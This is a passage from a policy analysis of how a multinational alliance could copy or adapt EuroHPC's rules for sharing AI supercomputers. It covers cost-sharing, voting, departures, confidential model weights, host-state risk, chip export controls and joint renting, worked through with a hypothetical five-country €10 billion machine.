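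Small countries such as Estonia and Norway could not have bought, on their own, a machine that runs one job on thousands of GPUs. Without EuroHPC, their researchers would have depended on computing time lent by larger countries, as they did under PRACE.

This comparison does not show how much of the spending was new. Some governments may have paid more because the EU matched their money, while others may have used EuroHPC to replace national purchases already planned. Switzerland and the UK are unusually strong in research computing, so they are a poor guide to what Portugal or Bulgaria would have done. The evidence supports the conclusion that pooling gave small members access they could not have bought and gave large members bigger machines, but it is too weak to establish whether Europe as a whole has more computing power than it would have had without EuroHPC.

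## Which rules would work in a wider alliance

Canada has joined EuroHPC on the EU's terms, so it cannot host a machine or vote on where one goes. A group of equals, such as Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and a few EU countries, would have to write its own rules. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 use EuroHPC as a model or a warning for such a group, and they differ on which parts to keep.

### Proposals that invoke EuroHPC

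The proposal that most closely copies EuroHPC comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a research institution with its own very large computers, costing €30–35 billion over three years. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. CFG recommends a joint undertaking because it can take money from the EU, governments and companies, and because EuroHPC was operational ten months after the Commission proposed it. CFG also cites EuroHPC as a precedent for weighted voting.

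CFG calls EuroHPC a "cautionary tale" because of its slow hiring, which CFG blames on unclear responsibilities and restrictive staff rules. The Council of the EU imposed those rules by writing the EU's staff regulations into EuroHPC's founding law. CFG is therefore wrong to think that EuroHPC adopted them voluntarily, and the institution CFG proposes would need a different law to avoid them. The ten months are also less impressive than they sound, because LUMI took another three and a half years to become fully operational after its host was chosen. CFG also wants the UK, Switzerland and Canada to be full founding members, which EuroHPC's rules on sites and votes would not allow.

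CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, rejects this approach. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* gives its reasons: a treaty between governments created CERN, only public money funds it, and neither industry nor the Commission controls it. EuroHPC doesn't meet the condition on control because the Commission holds half the votes, and the gigafactories also use private money. Two of CAIRNE's leaders repeat the call for a treaty in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*. Europe's existing treaty-based research bodies have offered their governance models as a foundation, according to EMBL's *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025). CFG objects that a new treaty would take too long.

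In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership that extends beyond Europe to other "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with strong AI skills. They argue that each country can pay for its own use of a model, because the cost of running it grows with the number of users, while the cost of training it is the same however many countries use it. They expect the hardware for a leading training cluster to cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028.

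Abecassis and colleagues counted JUPITER, Alice Recoque and five gigafactories as starting capacity, and expected each gigafactory to have over 100,000 chips by 2027. This part of the plan is out of date. EuroHPC has not yet chosen a gigafactory, the first may not open until 2029, and governments will control a minority of its computing time.

Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, propose a company modelled on the aircraft maker that European governments built up together. Through it, countries would share computing power and the first stage of training, and each would adapt the models to its own language and market. Tan and Jackson's group rejects research consortia, including a CERN for AI, because it thinks they have the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital. It also warns about Silo AI, which trained the Poro model on LUMI and was then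 bought by the American chip company AMD. Europe can still use Poro, which is openly available, but no longer controls the company.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an allied public-private partnership, led by the United States, that could complement or replace EuroHPC. This would ease access to American chips, but it would put the other members under the leadership of a government that many of them want to depend on less.

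### Rules that need only a contract

The easiest rule to copy is to give each member computing time in proportion to the money it contributes. LUMI's members already divide their national share this way by agreement. An alliance would have to specify in its contract which costs count as contributions, because that choice can shift several percent of a machine's computing time from one member to another.

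Shared accounting also works across borders. The host can have its costs and hours certified, and a neutral member can run the software that records usage, as Estonia's University of Tartu does for LUMI. EuroHPC's director must report each year how much time each country used. A member that suspects the host of favouring its own researchers can check these figures without going to court.

A wider alliance needs rules for what states pay to join late and whose computing time can be cut to make room for them. Under EuroHPC's rules, a newcomer's contribution cannot reduce the EU's share of the machine, and an alliance could protect its common share in the same way. It should charge newcomers for the remaining computing hours at their current value, because a share of the original price would be too much for ageing chips.

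An alliance can easily borrow the criteria and outside experts that EuroHPC uses to choose a host, but the competition itself is harder to copy. A country that loses a EuroHPC competition owes nothing for the winner's machine. An alliance building a single site would need the losers' money, so members would have to promise their contributions before they knew where the machine would go. Five partners together paid €56 million for LUMI-AI in Finland, which suggests that such promises would be much smaller than what governments spend at home.

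### Rules that rest on the EU

The other rules depend on institutions that a wider alliance would lack. Each has a substitute, but a weaker one:

| EuroHPC rule | Possible substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The EU budget pays up to half | Members give part of their contributions to a common pool | Any parliament can cut its payment, and no outside money rewards those that pay |
| EU law binds the members | A treaty, or a contract between national agencies | A treaty takes years, and a government can override a contract with a new law |
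| The EU's court settles disputes | Arbitration in a neutral country | The winner may be unable to enforce the ruling against a state |
| A majority can bind the rest | Weighted votes in the founding agreement | An outvoted member can stop paying |
| Research networks and user support already exist | Links between national networks, with reviewers from national agencies | Uneven service, and different laws on data |

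The EU's common budget would be the hardest part to replace. It gives governments a reason to pay, because the EU adds to their money, and it creates computing time that belongs to no country. A wider alliance could create shared computing time by pooling its members' contributions, but it would have no outside money to encourage them to pay. Each government would see exactly how much it was spending on other countries' researchers, and the largest contributor would probably ask for computing time worth as much as it had paid in.

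EU law also gives EuroHPC protections that an alliance would have to negotiate one by one. For example, the EU's anti-fraud office and public prosecutor can inspect a site, and the EU's protocol on privileges and immunities covers EuroHPC's property.

Majority voting works in the EU partly because a government that loses one vote accepts the result, knowing it will soon need the others' support on something else. Japan and Canada have fewer such ties with a consortium in Finland. An alliance should therefore use majority votes for choices such as the supplier and the timetable, and require unanimity before it asks members for more money.

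Networks are the smallest problem. GÉANT, which connects Europe's national research networks, already has links to other continents, and AI training jobs can run far from their users. Building up advice and training for new users would take longer.

### Five countries and €10 billion

In a hypothetical example of how the rules would interact, five countries put €10 billion into one machine in country A, with €7 billion to buy it and €3 billion to run it for five years. Each country pays the same share of the running cost as of the purchase cost. They put 30% of the computing time in a common pool and divide the other 70% in proportion to what each country contributed.

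The machine has 200,000 H100-equivalents, at a lifetime cost of €50,000 each. That is between JUPITER's figure of about €21,000 and the €70,000 implied by the earlier gigafactory example. If the machine ran continuously, each H100-equivalent would cost about €1.14 an hour.

| | Contribution (€ billion) | Share of time | Whole-machine months per year | Share if A pays €1 billion more | Share if C leaves |
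|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (host) | 4.0 | 28.0% | 3.4 | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| B | 2.5 | 17.5% | 2.1 | 15.9% | 21.9% |
| C | 2.0 | 14.0% | 1.7 | 12.7% | – |
| D | 1.0 | 7.0% | 0.8 | 6.4% | 8.8% |
| E | 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.4 | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Common share | – | 30.0% | 3.6 | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Copying EuroHPC's 75% majority for tenders would give A a veto, because the other four countries have only 60% of the votes. A better rule would require support from at least three countries that together provide at least 60% of the money. The other four could then outvote A, and A and B could not decide alone.

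### A higher power bill or a departure

A machine of this size might draw 300 megawatts, or about 2.6 million megawatt-hours a year. If electricity cost €75 more per megawatt-hour than planned, A would pay almost €1 billion extra over five years. Under EuroHPC's approach, A would get extra computing time in return, and its partners would lose an eleventh of theirs even though they had paid everything they promised.

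Fixed shares would avoid this, but A would get nothing in return for the bill it paid and would have a reason to run the machine below full power. Splitting the bill by contribution would cost E about €50 million, a tenth more than it had agreed to pay. The fairest rule is probably for members to share any change in the wholesale market price and for the host to pay for changes in its own taxes and grid charges, which its government controls.

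If C instead leaves at the end of year three, it will have paid €1.76 billion and would owe another €240 million for the last two years. If it refuses to pay, the others can cover its €120 million a year and take over its 14% share of the machine's time. They would get those hours for about €0.49 each, less than half the machine's average hourly cost. So once the members have bought the machine, a departure mainly hurts the country that leaves.

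This holds only if C gets no refund. By EuroHPC's default formula, the machine would still be worth 40% of its price after three years, and C's share would be worth €560 million. Letting members claim that money would encourage them to leave as the chips aged. The alliance could instead let C sell its share to another approved country.

A member that leaves before the alliance places its order does far more damage, because a fifth of the purchase money would disappear. The alliance should collect that money before it signs with a supplier. EuroHPC's six months' notice would also be too short. CFG points to CERN, whose members commit for at least seven years.

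### Four months on the whole machine

Country B now wants all 200,000 chips for four months to train a model. Its share gives it only 2.1 months of the full system a year, so it must borrow 1.9 months from the others. Even the host's yearly share would not cover four months.

Borrowed time should carry interest because chips lose value. If computing gets a quarter cheaper every year, an hour repaid two years later is worth 56% of the hour lent. B would owe 3.4 months for the 1.9 it borrowed, and repaying them would use up more than a year and a half of its share. B's training would also stop everyone else's work for four months, including any services that hospitals or companies ran on the machine. If B could take at most 70% of the chips, the common share could keep running, but training would take almost six months.

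The same run is much easier as a joint project, because the common share provides 3.6 months of machine time a year, nearly enough for one such run. But the run would leave almost no common time for scientists that year. Based on the earlier estimate of training times, a frontier model of late 2026 would need five to six months on this machine, or about a year and a half of the common share.

EuroHPC's rules offer little help in deciding whose work should stop for a long training run, because its research competitions divide a machine among many projects. For the gigafactories, the Council of the European Union requires reserved capacity and scheduling priority for EU-funded research, but only within the EU's own share. An alliance that wants to train frontier models should schedule long runs a year ahead and specify whose work has to stop for them, because otherwise the host's operators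 will in practice decide.

### Confidential work

EuroHPC's open-science rule suits climate research but not a frontier model, whose weights (its trained parameters) could help someone carry out cyberattacks. An alliance could keep the rule for ordinary research in the common share of computing time and let countries do confidential work in their own shares. But the joint model would be trained in the common share, so the open-science rule would apply to the model that is most dangerous to publish.

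CFG suggests a better test, based on what a model can do. The institution it proposes would publish most models, license riskier ones to selected companies, and keep the most dangerous on its own servers, where outsiders could use them but not copy the weights. It would also separate sensitive programmes from open ones and limit some countries to the open ones. Members might pay for a model and then disagree about whether it was too dangerous to share, so they should decide before training who may stop its release.

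### The host government and the machine

A host government could order the operator to stop a job, cut off the electricity or seize the machine. In the EU, the protocol on privileges and immunities generally bars national authorities from seizing EuroHPC's property without the EU court's permission. An alliance could put a similar promise in a treaty, but an arbitrator could not physically force the host to turn the machine back on.

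Technical measures would at least limit the damage. Staff from several member countries could run the site, and the system could require keys from two governments to decrypt a model's weights. The project could also copy the full training state abroad every day. For a model with a trillion parameters, this might take up 16 terabytes, which a link of one terabit per second can transfer in about two minutes. If the host seized the site, its partners would lose the hardware but could continue the training elsewhere, provided they could find enough chips.

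These backups make the model harder to keep secret, because every extra copy gives thieves another target and gives another government physical access to the model. One encrypted copy in a second member country seems a reasonable compromise. A second large site would give better protection, but it would split the machine and weaken the case for pooling.

### The chip supplier's government

An alliance would depend on American chips as much as EuroHPC does, and new export restrictions could leave it with a half-finished machine. If the United States again sorted countries into groups with different chip limits, as it planned to in January 2025, the host's group would determine how many chips all five members could have. The country with the cheapest electricity might then be the wrong host if its limit were low.

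The alliance should get export licences for the whole order before construction starts, and pay only as the chips arrive. If deliveries stopped halfway, the members would still have up to €3.5 billion of the purchase budget in the example. At €2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 40,000 H100s for five years, replacing less than half of the 100,000 missing chips.

Joint buying might also give governments more bargaining power, and so better prices and earlier delivery. The Council of the European Union lets EuroHPC negotiate framework contracts for scarce parts such as AI processors, and gigafactory consortia can then use those contracts. Governments could copy this rule without sharing a machine, though a purchase contract cannot override an export ban.

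Diplomacy may matter more. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined only in June 2026, after France initially opposed it. Brookings sees this as a sign that middle powers will keep joining Washington's frameworks until they build a complementary one of their own. They would be in a stronger position if they negotiated over chip supplies before spending billions on a building to house the chips.

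### Copy EuroHPC, copy the gigafactories or rent

The best reason to copy EuroHPC is public control. Its members can decide what a machine is used for, guarantee hours to small countries, and interrupt other work for a project they all support. The cost is also low. The machine in the example would provide 8.8 billion GPU-hours over five years, while €10 billion would buy only 5 billion at €2 an hour. This model suits a small group of countries that trust the host and want to train models together. They would have to accept a slow start and replace the EU's money.

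The gigafactory form needs less trust, because governments mainly buy computing time and private investors bear the construction risks. It can also create far more capacity. If €10 billion of guaranteed purchases equalled 34% of the equipment cost, as in the EU's scheme, they would support about €29 billion of equipment, enough for about 735,000 H100-equivalents at the earlier price. The governments' 5 billion hours would use only about 16% of this capacity, but the rest would also be on their territory. European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of over 3,000 AI companies, fully supports the gigafactories as critical infrastructure. However, investors have yet to show that they will put up the other two thirds, and governments would have to negotiate for any run that needed most of a site.

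Renting existing capacity together is the quickest option and the easiest to leave. It needs no host, new building or agreement on ownership. It may also cost less than the price of €2 per GPU-hour suggests, because prices could fall. If the five countries spent €2 billion a year for five years, they would get 5 billion GPU-hours at a constant price. If prices fell by 20% a year, they would get about 8.2 billion, almost as many as from their own machine.

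Two recent analyses support using foreign suppliers. ICLE's *Build AI, Don't Block Access* argues that access to frontier computing increasingly determines who can train and use the best systems. It warns that the EU's pursuit of digital sovereignty is a trap. AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* (2026) presents partnerships with Gulf states as a practical way for European countries to add capacity and use a wider range of providers.

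The main objection to renting is that a foreign government could end the rental at once, whereas chips the alliance already owned would probably keep working. Abecassis and colleagues accept renting as a start but warn that it creates serious vulnerabilities over time. For countries that have not yet chosen a host or agreed on a treaty, the most sensible first step is still a joint rental contract of two or three years, split between providers in different countries. They could then test their rules for sharing computing time and secrets before placing €7 billion of hardware in one member's territory.
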